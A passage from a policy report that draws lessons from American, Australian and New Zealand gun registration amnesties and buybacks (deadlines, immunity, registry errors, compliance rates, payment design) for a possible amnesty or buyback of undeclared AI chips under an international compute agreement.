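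Repeated amnesties would also weaken the deadline, because owners could wait for the next one. Someone might build a new weapon in the hope of making it legal. Shea tried to meet this objection by proposing an amnesty only for weapons that people could have registered in 1968. He argued that their owners were mostly families and collectors and that the guns were very unlikely to be used in crimes. Officials would have to determine when each gun was made, which is difficult for a gun assembled from parts at home. A similar cutoff would be easier to apply to AI chips, because only a few companies make them and each model has a known release date.

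Larson argued for an amnesty more as a way to fix the registry than as a way to help owners. He wrote that a well-publicized amnesty would let people correct faulty records, and that defendants would then find it harder to blame a missing entry on the government. It would also protect owners whose papers had burned or been stolen.

The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of May 19, 1986 banned civilians from possessing machine guns except those already lawfully possessed. This fixed the legal supply, and machine guns registered in 1968 became scarce and valuable. Some people think the ban also prevents a new amnesty from covering machine guns. Shea disagrees, arguing that Congress normally says so when it overrides a power it granted earlier. He also acknowledges that collectors might worry about the value of their guns if more came onto the market. A chip agreement that restricted new production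 could create the same opposition. Owners who had declared on time would hold scarce chips, and they would lose money if the government admitted thousands of chips declared late.

Silencers differed from machine guns because manufacturers could keep making and registering them. *Over 1 Million NFA Forms Processed 6 Million Suppressors* (2026) reports that the number on the register rose from 83,627 in 2000 to almost 6 million in April 2026. Any silencers that owners failed to register in 1968 must now be a tiny share of the total. Chips that an amnesty missed would likewise matter less each year if factories kept making and registering new ones. If an agreement froze production, the missing chips would remain a significant share of the world's computing capacity until they wore out.

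### Weapons that the registry lost

A declaration does not help inspectors if the government loses it. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's 2007 report *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* examined the registry after citizens complained that its errors could lead to wrongful convictions. The registry then covered almost 2 million weapons.

The reviewers surveyed the ATF investigators who compare dealers' stock with the register. Of the 299 who responded, 139 (46.5 percent) said they found a discrepancy always or most of the time. A total of 133 (44.4 percent) said the registry was usually or always at fault, and only six said the dealer was at fault most of the time. These figures measure how often investigators found a problem during an inspection, not the share of records that were wrong, so a dealer with 500 correct entries and one wrong one would still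 count as having a discrepancy.

Errors arose because registry staff, with no comprehensive manual and little consistent training, entered data in different ways. The software could also create two records for one weapon, and blank fields could hide old records from a search. When one form listed several weapons, changing the entry for one could alter the entries for all of them. Investigators could resolve most discrepancies on the spot if the dealer had the paperwork, but about a quarter needed further research by registry staff.

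The inspector general found no case in which a registry error had led to a wrongful prosecution or seizure, but critics still had reason to worry. In a talk quoted in the Congressional Record (1996), a registry official named Busey told colleagues that staff always testified in court that the database was 100 percent accurate, but that this "may not be 100 percent true". Larson calculated that ATF might have re-registered at least 119 weapons between 1992 and 1996 after losing the original records.

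If the record of a declaration is lost, an owner who declared in good faith can be worse off than if there had been no amnesty, because he has told the authorities about an item that the register now shows as illegal. The law requires firearm owners to keep their proof of registration for this reason. Chip owners would also need a receipt, especially if governments moved their chips to new sites. One mistyped serial number could make a declared chip look missing and, at the same inspection, make it seem that an undeclared chip had turned up.

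### Immunity for chip owners and their staff

A general chip register would probably not raise the self-incrimination problem in *Haynes*. If every owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents had to report, most would have bought their chips lawfully, and the form would resemble the ordinary regulatory paperwork that the Court distinguished from the firearms form. A late declaration could raise it, because only people who had already missed the deadline would file one, and a form that asked how they obtained the chips might also reveal a breach of export law. An individual in the United States could refuse to answer and might have a defense if prosecuted for staying silent. The government could require an answer by granting use immunity, and could then prosecute anyone who still refused.

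Companies cannot refuse on this ground, because the privilege against self-incrimination belongs to individuals. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the person who keeps a company's records cannot cite the risk of incriminating himself as a reason to withhold them. Braswell was the president and sole shareholder of two companies whose records a grand jury had demanded. Prosecutors could use what the records contained, but could not tell the jury that Braswell personally had handed them over.

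The firearms law made the same distinction, since both immunity provisions protect only "a natural person". They did not stop prosecutors from using a company's 1968 registration form against it. Most AI chips belong to companies and universities, so a chip amnesty that copied this wording would exclude the owners of nearly all the capacity. The government could compel them to declare without offering immunity, but that would not help it find an undeclared server. It would need to offer companies something else, such as the reduced penalties that some US regulators give firms that report their own violations.

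Use immunity would matter most to individual owners and to employees. Suppose an engineer at a small company bought 24 smuggled H100s on her manager's instructions and is now the only person who can describe the purchase accurately. The company might only be fined for declaring late, while she could face a criminal charge based on the invoices attached to its form. If the immunity covered only the company as the declarant, she would have good reason to advise against declaring. The immunity would have to explicitly cover employees who prepare the form or supply information for it, as well as the owner who signs it.

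## American gun registration deadlines since 1989 and what happened to late forms

Since 1989 several states have banned the sale of certain semiautomatic guns but let people keep those they already owned if they registered them by a deadline. In 2023 the federal government made a similar offer to owners of pistols fitted with a brace. None of these programs paid owners. A chip registry without a buyback would work the same way, since owners would keep their hardware and gain only the right to hold it legally. Officials had to decide what to do with late forms, which the draft chip agreement leaves open.

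### California reopens its deadline

California passed a ban on about 60 types of gun in 1989, after a man with an AK-47 killed five children in a Stockton schoolyard. People who had legally owned one before June 1 of that year could keep it by registering it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRA Challenge to California Gun Law Fails*. The registration deadline was the end of 1990.

By late November 1990, California owners had registered only 5,150 guns. Newspapers then reported the poor response and the penalties for missing the deadline, and applications rose to more than 2,000 a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Assault Gun Registration Rush Is On*. When the deadline passed, the state had registered 13,375 guns and was processing about 5,000 more applications, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Roughly seven in ten of that combined total had come in during the last few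 weeks. The Trace's *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (2015) gave California's figure as about 7,000, close to the count in the middle of that rush.

Most estimates put the number of such guns in California at about 300,000, so owners had registered about 6 percent. The Los Angeles Times (1990) attributed the estimate to both the National Rifle Association (NRA) and the state's Department of Justice, but warned that nobody could be certain. The figure is more credible because these opponents agreed on it, unless both were repeating the same guess.

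Owners who mailed their forms late, in January 1991, were reporting themselves for an offense with a minimum fine of $350. The retiring attorney general, John Van de Kamp, had a policy of giving their names to local police, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lungren Will Face Early Test on Late Gun Registration Policy*. His successor, Dan Lungren, instead asked lawmakers to extend the registration period. Reason's *Disarming Approach* reported that the state did not plan to enforce registration actively while lawmakers considered the extension.

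California's legislature created a "forgiveness period". Under the state's Penal Code, prosecutors could not bring an illegal possession charge against an owner who registered during this period if the police had learned of the gun only through the registration. This protection did not cover people charged before 1992 over guns that the police already knew about. It resembles the use immunity that Congress granted in 1968. The California Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives March 31, 1992, as the registration deadline for this group of guns.

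Lungren also accepted registrations after the reopened period ended, which led to a lawsuit, *Handgun Control, Inc. v. Lungren*, over whether he had the power to do so. Owners carried most of the risk, because if an attorney general can't lawfully accept a late form, the owner who sent it has no valid registration and has given the state a signed statement that he possesses a banned gun.

From 1991 to 1997, California's Department of Justice advised owners of SKS rifles that the state's ban covered only one SKS model. A man named Doss asked before bringing his SKS Sporter into California, and the department told him that it was legal. The Los Angeles Daily Journal's *A Case Of Accidental Criminals* (2012), which is sympathetic to the owners, reports that Doss gave up the rifle after the department reversed its position, and that prosecutors charged other owners who did not know of the problem.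 A promise to accept late chip declarations would need to be in the statute, because a later official could withdraw anything less.

A court can also authorize late registration. Some Californians sued, saying that faults in the state's website had prevented them from registering another class of rifle before the July 1, 2018 deadline. A federal court ordered the state to reopen registration from January 13 to April 12, 2022, about three and a half years after the deadline (California Department of Justice, 2021). Only people who had lawfully owned an eligible gun before 2017 and had tried to register it on time could use the new window. The Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group that announced the settlement, quoted a lawyer who thought it might protect tens of thousands of owners.

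### Late envelopes in Connecticut

Connecticut set a deadline of January 1, 2014, under a law it passed after the Newtown school shooting. Owners had to have their forms notarized and add a thumbprint. Some mailed their forms on December 31, but the holiday delayed the postmarks.

Connecticut Governor Dannel Malloy at first thought the problem might require legislation. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the state kept the forms and their envelopes in case lawmakers acted. In February Malloy's lawyer consulted the attorney general's office and found a narrower solution. According to *Gov. Malloy* (2014), from the governor's office, the agency could accept a late form if it had reason to believe the owner had tried to submit it on time.

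Connecticut agreed to accept late forms that were notarized by January 1 and postmarked by January 4. It expected to accept 160 applications for guns and 398 declarations of large-capacity magazines, according to Connecticut Public (2014). The agency did not need the power to move the deadline, because it was only deciding what counted as an attempt to meet it. A chip agency could probably use similar reasoning for a declaration delayed by a website failure, but not for an owner who first heard of the law after the deadline.

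Guns.com (2014) reported that more than 200 people had sent their forms too late even for this rule. The state police sent them a list of options, including permanently disabling the gun or selling it to a licensed dealer. The state held their signed and notarized statements that they owned the guns illegally, though Gun Digest reported that officials did not pass these to prosecutors.

These late filers were worse off than people who had sent nothing. Cohen (2014) reported in *New Gun Law Poses New Questions About Those Who Break It* that failing to register was a felony and that thousands of residents may have committed it, but officials had no way to identify them and no plans to round them up. Anyone who still had an unregistered gun in February could see that staying silent was safer. A safe harbor for late declarations would remove that incentive if owners knew its terms before they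 filed.

State representative Penny Bacchiochi asked a legislative committee to consider moving the deadline by six months, saying that many people were still unaware of the law. Her proposal would have helped both the people who received letters and those who had not yet come forward.

### Uncertain totals in Connecticut and New York

Connecticut residents registered 50,016 guns, according to a newspaper report quoted by The Truth About Guns. The best-known estimate of the number left unregistered comes from a Hartford Courant columnist who cited industry analysts. The Trace quotes the columnist as calling the estimate conservative but also putting the number at "perhaps as high as 350,000". Owners registered about one gun in eight if 350,000 went unregistered, or about half if the true number was 50,000.

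New York's SAFE Act, passed in January 2013, gave owners until April 2014 to register the guns it covered. The state police refused to say how many guns people had registered until lawyer Paloma Capanna sued on behalf of a radio host. The court held that the law kept individual forms secret but not the totals, according to Hudson Valley One's *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (2016). The police then disclosed that 23,847 people had applied to register 44,485 guns.

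Reports often convert this to a compliance rate of 4 percent. That rate assumes a total of about 1 million guns, a figure from the gun industry's trade association. NRA-ILA's *SAFE Act under assault* (2015), from the NRA's lobbying arm, cites one gun advocate's estimate of 2 million to 4 million, which would make the rate 1 or 2 percent. Other observers thought the total might be only in the hundreds of thousands. If it were 300,000, the rate would be 15 percent.

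Most of the high estimates came from the gun industry and gun-rights advocates, and a low compliance rate helped their argument that registration does not work. Their guesses about the number of registrations were also poor. Shortly before the state released its figures, *Despite Cuomo's Efforts, SAFE Act Data Will Be Made Available To Public* (2015), an article in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, gave estimates of 3,000 to 5,000, about a tenth of the real number.

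### The 2023 window for pistol braces

A stabilizing brace is a rear attachment for steadying a heavy pistol against the forearm. Many people rested it against the shoulder instead, which made the pistol work like a short rifle. The 1934 Act requires owners to register short rifles. In 2012 ATF decided that the first such brace did not turn a pistol into a rifle. It reversed that position for most braced pistols in *Factoring Criteria for Firearms With Attached "Stabilizing Braces"* (2023) and gave owners 120 days, until May 31, 2023, to comply.

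ATF waived the usual $200 tax for people who registered on time and said it would penalize only conduct after the window closed. It based both decisions on its enforcement discretion. ATF did not think this discretion allowed it to permanently exempt existing guns from registration, because their owners would then be violating the statute indefinitely. It also rejected a buyback as too expensive and difficult to run.

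Owners had filed 125,000 applications by the end of April, according to remarks by ATF's deputy director at an industry conference, reported in GunsAmerica's *Of the 40 Million Pistol Braces In Circulation, Here's How Many*. The final total was 255,162, according to an ATF spokesman quoted in GunMag Warehouse's *Massive Non-Compliance with ATF's Pistol Brace Rule*. About half of the applications therefore arrived in the last month.

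ATF estimated that manufacturers had made 3 million to 7 million of these guns, so the applications covered 4 to 9 percent of them. Critics prefer a range of 10 million to 40 million, which they attribute to a 2021 report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff. That range would put the share at 0.6 to 2.6 percent. But the upper figure would mean one brace for every eight people in the country, and GunsAmerica describes the range as unofficial. *Gun Control* (2023), a later Congressional Research Service paper on the final rule, said only that the rule would affect "several million individuals".

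Even an accurate count of braces would not show how many owners broke the rule, because owners could comply without registering by permanently removing the brace, fitting a barrel of at least 16 inches, destroying the gun or handing it in. An owner who threw away a brace at home left no record of having complied. One commenter on the draft rule guessed that 70 percent of owners would dispose of their braces. In that case, 900,000 of 3 million guns would have remained, and the applications would have covered 28 percent of those. ATF also received a comment predicting that people would remove the brace and reattach it when convenient, so the true effect is uncertain.

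Some owners may also have applied because they wanted to fit an ordinary shoulder stock. They could do so once the pistol was registered as a short-barreled rifle, and the window let them register without paying the $200 tax. ATF had worried about such registrations when it drafted the rule, and in a 2025 notice it acknowledged that some applicants might already have attached stocks.

Opponents sued within weeks. On May 23, 2023, eight days before the deadline, a federal appeals court stopped ATF from enforcing the rule against one group of plaintiffs. By mid-June, similar orders covered the members of four national advocacy groups and the customers of two manufacturers. A Texas judge suspended the rule nationwide on November 8, and another struck it down on June 13, 2024. ATF recounts this history in *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached "Stabilizing Braces"*, its 2026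 proposal to repeal the rule. The agency says it never actively enforced the rule and investigated nobody solely for possessing a braced gun. It also concedes that the criteria were so hard to apply that owners might not have known whether the rule covered them.

The registration requirement then largely disappeared. In August 2026, a Texas judge's order took effect, ending registration of short-barreled rifles, silencers and certain other weapons for the parties to one case. On October 9, the Justice Department stopped enforcing the requirement more widely, except in about 15 states whose own laws rely on the federal process (Richer 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*). Machine guns still require registration. Most people who ignored the 2023 deadline lost nothing by waiting, while those who registered had given the government their fingerprints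 and a description of the gun.

### Why so few owners registered

| Program | Registrations | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1990 | about 18,400 | 300,000 | 6% |
| Connecticut, 2014 | 50,016 | up to 400,000 | at least 12.5% |
| New York, 2014 | 44,485 | 300,000 to 4 million | 1–15% |
| Pistol braces, ATF estimate | 255,162 | 3 to 7 million | 4–9% |
| Pistol braces, higher estimate | 255,162 | 10 to 40 million | 0.6–2.6% |

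The California row includes applications that the state was still processing. The 300,000 in the New York row is an illustrative figure for "hundreds of thousands".

Overestimates of how many guns people owned can explain part of these low shares, but probably not all. Connecticut residents registered more guns than New Yorkers did, and about six times as many per person. The two laws defined the banned guns differently, and gun ownership differs between the states. But Connecticut is unlikely to have had six times as many of these guns per person, so owners in New York were probably less willing to register or less aware that they had to.

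California's December rush is the best evidence that ignorance and procrastination held down registration. A few weeks of publicity about penalties brought in more than twice as many guns as the previous year and a half. Most of those owners can't have decided to refuse on principle. Lungren blamed poor publicity for the rest of the shortfall. T.J. Johnston, who chaired a gun owners' group, said that most people who missed the deadline were refusing on principle. But he was judging from his own contacts, who were probably more committed than the average owner.

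Other owners seem to have refused mainly because they were unlikely to be caught. GBH's *Flouting the Law, Some New Yorkers Won't Register Guns* (2015) reports that Joseph Fuller of Cohoes, New York, gave his full name and said that he saw no need to register his gun and that friends had advised him not to bother. In the earlier inequality, Fuller's estimate of p was close to zero, so even a small inconvenience was enough to keep him from registering.

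The expectation of winning in court probably mattered most for braces, since the first injunction came just before the deadline and injunctions could cover owners who belonged to an advocacy group. It is impossible to say how many people waited for this reason, because the figures do not separate them from those who removed the brace or had never heard of the rule. Chip owners might also wait if they expected a court to strike down the domestic law or a new government to leave the agreement.

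The timing of registrations also suggests that a longer window may achieve little by itself. Californians had about 19 months and brace owners had four, yet in both programs at least half the forms arrived near the end. A chip agency would need enough staff and computing capacity for a rush in the final weeks. It could also write to the buyers named in manufacturers' sales records well before the deadline, so that fewer owners miss it because they didn't know about it.

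To avoid the confusion over braces, the agency should also require a short form from anyone who sells, dismantles or gives up a covered cluster during the window. Otherwise it could not tell a laboratory that had lawfully sold its servers from one that had hidden them.

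## Australia's 1996–97 gun buyback

In 1996 and 1997 Australian governments paid owners the market price for about 640,000 guns that had recently become illegal. The buyback probably captured a larger share of the covered guns than most of the American registration programs, which paid nothing. Owners also handed in machine guns and even aircraft cannon that had been illegal for years, which officials had not planned for. A chip buyback would have the same problem with smuggled chips.

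### How the buyback worked

On April 28, 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later the national, state and territory governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading or pump-action shotguns. Owners would have 12 months to hand them in for payment under an amnesty, which in most states ran from October 1, 1996, to September 30, 1997.

According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), officials used magazine advertisements, importers' recommended prices and advice from leading retailers to value about 340 new and used models as of March 1996, before the massacre. Every state was supposed to use the same price list, so that owners would not take their guns to whichever state paid most. To fund the scheme, the national government increased the Medicare levy, an income tax that supports public health insurance,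 by 0.2 percentage points for one year, which it expected to raise about A$500 million.

South Australia at first planned to stop paying at the end of December 1996 but keep the amnesty open until September. Owners who turned in guns after December would have received immunity but no money. The national government then asked the state to keep paying for two more months to collect unregistered guns.

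Statutory penalties rose sharply. In New South Wales, possessing a banned gun could bring up to 14 years in prison. Reuter and Mouzos, in *Australia* (2003), a chapter on the buyback and its effects, found that the state's courts were lenient about the lesser offense of possessing a gun without a license. Of 284 people whose main conviction was for that offense, only 11 went to prison. Most paid a fine, which averaged A$439.

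By the end of the buyback, owners had surrendered about 640,000 banned guns and received about A$304 million, or A$475 per gun. The national government also gave the states about A$57 million for administration and set aside A$4 million for national publicity. A tally from August 2001 put the total at about 660,000 guns. For that total, Reuter and Mouzos give A$359.6 million as the sum paid to owners, but the state payments in their table add up to only A$324.6 million. The lower figure is probably correct, because elsewhere they give total spending of about A$320 million.

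Owners surrendered guns at a fairly steady rate. The states had collected about 450,000 by mid-1997, roughly three-quarters of the way through the buyback, so about 30 percent of the total arrived in the remaining time. In California's 1990 registration and the federal program for pistol braces, by contrast, at least half the forms came in near the end. Payment may have helped keep the pace steady, since owners who came early got their money sooner. The states also sent mobile collection units to rural areas.

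### How many banned guns owners handed in

National estimates of the share of banned guns collected range widely, from 40 to 80 percent, because nobody knew how many existed before the buyback. Some states had no gun register before 1996. The states' rough estimates added up to about 1.5 million banned guns, which would mean owners handed in about 43 percent of them. A share of 80 percent would mean there had been only about 800,000.

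| Place | Banned guns collected | Estimated share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | about 640,000–660,000 | 40–80% | competing estimates of the total |
| Tasmania | 34,584 | 90% | state police estimate |
| New South Wales | 155,774 | perhaps 50% | campaign group's estimate |
| Queensland | 130,893 | perhaps 50% | campaign group's estimate |
| Victoria | about 210,000 | about 76% of registered guns | state register |
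| Australian Capital Territory | 5,380 | about 96% of registered guns | territory register |

The estimates for New South Wales and Queensland come from Gun Control Australia, which campaigned for stricter laws. Reuter and Mouzos note that the shooters' lobby had been more prominent in those two states. The massacre had happened in Tasmania, which may have made owners there more willing to give up their guns.

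Victoria's gun register allows a better estimate. Owners there had registered 750,000 guns, 220,000 of which were banned, and they handed in about 210,000 banned guns. A fifth of those handed in, about 42,000, had never been registered. The other 168,000 were about 76 percent of the registered guns that were banned. Including the unregistered guns would misleadingly raise the figure to 95 percent. Reuter and Mouzos give "about 70 percent", somewhat lower than their own numbers imply.

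The 76 percent figure may understate compliance. Farmers could keep some of the banned types for their work, so some of the remaining 52,000 guns may have been legal. If 20,000 of them were, owners handed in 84 percent of the registered guns they had to give up.

The unregistered guns push the estimate the other way. If the 42,000 handed in were half of all the unregistered banned guns in Victoria, owners handed in about 69 percent of all banned guns in the state. If they were a quarter, the share was 54 percent. A chip agency comparing declarations with manufacturers' sales records would likewise need to count recorded and unrecorded chips separately. Otherwise, declarations of smuggled chips could offset missing recorded chips and make the count look more complete than it was.

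The Australian Capital Territory's register also gives some evidence about the effect of extending a deadline. Owners there had registered 3,800 of the banned guns and had surrendered about 3,350 of them by May 10, 1997, a week before the territory's original deadline. The territory then extended the deadline to September 30, and by the end only 144 were outstanding. Some of the guns surrendered after May 10 would have come in before the original deadline anyway, but the extension probably helped. The territory was also a favorable case for an extension, because the police knew the names of the 137 people who still had the guns.

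In mid-1997, the national government surveyed about 2,400 people by telephone to measure compliance. Roughly 27 percent of those who had owned a banned gun said they still had one, and 84 percent of this group said they would probably surrender it. If everyone who said so had done it, about 96 percent of owners would have complied. But the survey results implied that about 500,000 adults had disposed of a gun because of the new laws, when the states had collected only about 450,000 banned guns. Many gun owners have more than one, so the number of guns should have been higher than the number of people. Some respondents may have sold a gun or handed in a type that was still legal, but others probably told the interviewer what they thought they should have done.

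### Why Australia cannot show the effect of price

Measuring how much payment affects turnout would require offering similar owners different amounts. Australia offered the same price for the same gun almost everywhere, so differences in turnout between states must have other causes, such as local politics or how many people already owned guns.

Average payments per gun differed between states mainly because owners handed in different kinds of guns, so comparing payments with compliance can mislead. Tasmania had the highest estimated compliance and paid an average of A$568 per gun, while Western Australia paid A$364. Tasmania's total may also include about A$2 million paid to a dealer for five tonnes of machine-gun parts.

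Comparing Australia with the United States has similar problems. Australians were paid but had to give up their guns, while Americans who registered could keep theirs. Australia also publicized its laws far more effectively. In a 1997 survey, over 95 percent of Australians knew of the new laws and 56 percent strongly favored them, whereas many American owners had apparently never heard of the rules they were breaking. Payment probably raised the Australian total, but there is no way to tell by how much.

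The buyback offered immunity and the market price, so an ordinary owner had reason to surrender a banned gun even if the police were unlikely to find it. Owners who refused may have valued their guns at more than the market price, or expected to need them.

Other owners may have been able to sell their guns illegally for more than the buyback paid. New South Wales police later compared legal and illegal prices for five models of gun, and for four of them the illegal price was at least four times the legal one. Suppose the buyback offered A$500 for a rifle that would sell for A$2,000 on the black market. If an owner willing to sell illegally had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, he would do better to surrender the rifle only if the penalty were as bad for him as losing at least A$13,000.

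Chips could have the same problem if an agreement made them scarce. A buyback at pre-agreement prices would then pay well below what illegal buyers offered. Unlike most guns, chips also earn money while they run. If the buyback price stayed the same for a year, owners would have reason to keep their chips running until the last week and then collect the full amount. A price that fell each month would reduce that incentive.

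### Payment for weapons that were already illegal

The buyback was meant for people whose guns had just become illegal. Once it opened, owners in several states also brought in machine guns, grenade launchers and other weapons that had been illegal before 1996. In June 1996, the government of the Australian Capital Territory had asked for the guidelines to make clear that payment did not depend on whether the owner had held the gun legally, but the guidelines were not changed.

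The Office of Law Enforcement Coordination managed the scheme for the national government. From November 1996, it told state officials who asked that the national government would reimburse payments for any prohibited firearm, although the law covered only the newly banned types. The office had not consulted the attorney-general's office or senior officials in its own department, which kept sending money to the states without knowing of the promise.

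Press reports about aircraft cannon revealed the problem. The Northern Territory had bought 22 or 23 Second World War cannon (the audit gives both numbers) for about A$20,000 each, while Queensland had paid about A$2,500 each for the same type. The department sought legal advice in June 1997, and the office withdrew its promise. On October 2, two days after the buyback closed, Parliament passed a second law to permit the reimbursements.

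The auditors estimated that the states had spent at least A$7.5 million of national money, about 2.5 percent of all payments to owners, on weapons and parts that the original law did not cover. Lawyers advised that the department had lawfully advanced the money, since the law allowed it to fund the states' schemes. But it had no authority to reimburse the states for these purchases until Parliament changed the law.

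The Australian National Audit Office pointed out that officials could have offered these owners an amnesty without payment. South Australia and Western Australia did this, and people there still surrendered some weapons that had long been illegal. The audit does not give the number, so the two approaches cannot be compared. In New South Wales, owners handed in, without payment, 37,000 unlicensed guns of types that were still legal. They would have needed a license and secure storage to keep their guns, and many may have been glad to get rid of them.

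Victoria's officials thought paying for dangerous weapons was in the public interest because it took them out of circulation. The state spent A$882,000 on 247 of them, about A$3,600 each, or seven times the buyback's average payment per gun. Reuter and Mouzos describe the main objection, which applies to buybacks generally. Buyers of illegal guns have less to lose if the government might one day buy the guns back, and the same prospect can encourage theft.

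A chip agency would be in the same position with smuggled chips. If it paid market value for them, it would refund people who had broken export controls, and smugglers might bring in more chips while the buyback was open. It could reduce that risk by paying only for chips that were in the country before it announced the program, but owners would need to prove when the chips arrived, and few smugglers keep accurate records.

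Offering immunity without payment would avoid rewarding smugglers, but it might bring in few chips. Most people who have an old machine gun get little practical use from it, whereas a chip can earn money every day. In the earlier example of a $30,000 chip, an owner who received nothing would give it up only if the chance of detection was at least 37.5 percent. Letting owners keep using smuggled chips at a monitored site would cost the government less than buying them, but the owners would still benefit from the crime.

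Governments would need to write whichever option they chose into law before the program opened. They should also decide in advance how to treat parts. Australian dealers handed in spare parts by the tonne, and officials had to set prices for them partway through the program. Queensland at first let owners remove "inoperable" guns from its register. Two dealers used this rule to sell many guns, which people in other states then reassembled without any registration record. The draft chip agreement's rule on broken chips would avoid that mistake.

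### Unpaid amnesties since 1997

The buyback left many guns unregistered. In 2001, four years after it closed, New South Wales held a four-month amnesty that paid no compensation. People surrendered 5,772 guns and registered about 72,000, though some of these owners may simply have been late with their paperwork.

The amnesty also suggests that many owners may come forward without payment if they are allowed to keep the item. This would favor registration over compulsory surrender for chips, at least where the government can monitor how owners use them. However, the amnesty does not show that owners would register items they were forbidden to use as before.

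A national amnesty ran from July to September 2017. By early September, people had handed in 25,999 guns, more than half of them in New South Wales (The New Daily, 2017). The justice minister said the total had exceeded expectations. These amnesties offered no money, so they may have brought in inherited and unwanted guns more than guns their owners were determined to hide.

Since 2021 Australia has had a permanent national amnesty, in effect a safe harbor. Owners who find a gun in a dead relative's shed can hand it in without waiting for the next program. The disadvantage is that owners face no deadline. A chip register could combine a temporary amnesty with a permanent one by offering better terms during an opening window and a less generous safe harbor afterward.

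### The New South Wales buyback of 2026

Australia is now trying another paid buyback. On December 14, 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney. New South Wales then passed a law that limits recreational hunters to four guns and most other license holders, such as farmers and sport shooters, to ten, and tightens the rules for some types of gun. The state estimates that the changes affect up to 274,000 registered guns, about 24 percent of the total, and about 50,000 license holders (Albanese, Minns and colleagues, *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*).

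The buyback opened on November 2, 2026, and should last 12 months. This time the government pays only for legally held guns. The NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* directs anyone with an unlicensed gun to the permanent amnesty, as the auditors suggested for illegal weapons in 1997. The police already know who has the qualifying guns, so they can write to the owners. The payment therefore mostly compensates owners for their loss, while a buyback of smuggled chips would have to persuade people the government could not find to come forward.

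In the first month, owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946 (Xinhua, *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme*, 2026). The surrendered guns are only 0.7 percent of the 274,000, but that share is a poor measure of how willing owners were, because appointments were limited. *Gun buyback starts before rules are set* (Crosby, 2026) reported that only six police stations were taking guns in November, each with up to four appointments a day, which allowed about 500 appointments over 21 weekdays. The pending applications average about four guns each. If people who had already surrendered guns brought about as many, they filled nearly every appointment.

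Another 34 stations were due to join on December 1, and more in January. If 40 stations each took four people a day with four guns each, they would need about 430 working days to collect 274,000 guns, far longer than the scheme is due to last. The state will have to add many more appointments or extend the window. A chip agency that had to inspect and move hardware could have the same problem. It should accept a declaration on the day the owner files it, even if nobody can collect the chips for months.

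The national government offered to split the cost of the buyback equally with the states and territories, but by December only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had signed up. David Littleproud, the leader of the National Party, who opposes the scheme, said that Queensland, Victoria and the Northern Territory had declined, Tasmania was making its own arrangements, and South Australia had refused to change its laws (The Queenslander, *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback*, 2026). Western Australia ran its own buybacks between February 2024 and January 2026 and collected 83,764 guns, according to the WA Government's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered*.

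New South Wales currently pays fixed prices from A$450 for an air rifle to A$1,000 for a revolver or centrefire rifle. From early 2027, owners of guns worth at least A$3,000 will be able to pay for a valuation and receive up to A$10,000. Someone with a rifle worth A$3,500 could take A$1,000 now, or wait a few months for as much as A$3,500 minus the fee. The state advises owners who want a valuation not to use the current process.

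For cheaper guns, waiting brings no extra money under the announced rules. The Nightly's *NSW gun buyback could leave gun owners thousands out of pocket* describes a farmer who had paid A$2,900 for a gun and would get A$850. He would get the same in 2027 unless a valuer found the gun was worth A$100 more than he paid, which could more than triple the payment. Owners just below the threshold therefore have a strong reason to wait and argue about the value. But Premier Chris Minns said the state was paying more than the recommended retail price for many other types of gun, and their owners have good reason to hand them in early.

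Nobody has published the first month's surrenders by value, so it is too early to say how many owners are holding back, though the applications show that many are not. Owners have other reasons to delay. The new ownership limits have not yet taken effect, and the rules on who may keep more than ten guns are still in draft. In September the state opposition promised to freeze the buyback if it won office, and the next state election is due in March 2027.

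A chip buyback with a single flat price would also attract the least valuable hardware first, so the number of chips collected could rise quickly while most of the computing capacity stayed with its owners. If governments expected to raise the price later, they could promise to pay the difference to everyone who had already declared. One of Western Australia's buybacks instead set prices by how long ago the owner had first licensed the gun. It paid A$938 for a centrefire rifle licensed within the past six years and A$525 for one licensed earlier, according to the WA Government's *Voluntary Buyback Scheme*. Age is easy to check but only a rough guide to a gun's value, and New Zealand based its prices on condition instead.

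## New Zealand's six-month gun buyback and Canada's six-year amnesty

New Zealand and Canada both banned many semiautomatic guns and offered to pay owners for them, but they handled their deadlines differently. New Zealand stopped paying on December 20, 2019, nine months after it announced its ban. Canada announced its first ban in May 2020 and has since moved the end of its amnesty four times. The amnesty will now last at least seven years, although the government stopped accepting claims for payment in 2026.

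### What New Zealand offered

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Six days later the government reclassified some semiautomatic guns, and on April 11 Parliament passed a ban almost unanimously. The ban covered most semiautomatic guns, some pump-action shotguns, and their magazines and parts. Anyone who kept a banned gun after the amnesty could go to prison for up to five years.

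New Zealand's *Arms (Prohibited Firearms, Magazines, and Parts) Amendment Act 2019* protected owners only from charges of possessing a banned gun they already had. They could still be charged for selling it or carrying it in public. The amnesty ended on December 20, six months after the compensation rules took effect. The government could have extended it by order, without going back to Parliament, but chose not to.

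Police paid only people with a valid firearms license. Anyone else could hand in a gun and receive immunity but no money. Police had learned this rule from their Australian counterparts, whose buyback had ended up paying for weapons that were already illegal. For unlicensed owners, immunity depended partly on police discretion. The Act affirmed that police could decline to prosecute if possession was the only offense and prosecution would not serve the public interest.

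About 8.7 percent of the guns, or some 4,900, were handed in without payment. This figure probably overstates how many banned guns the unpaid offer attracted. New Zealand Police's *Amnesty & Buyback Performance Summary* (2019) reports that people had handed in 2,334 guns under the amnesty by September 23. It also lists 1,763 guns of types that were not banned, many of which were probably among the unpaid ones.

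### Paying by condition

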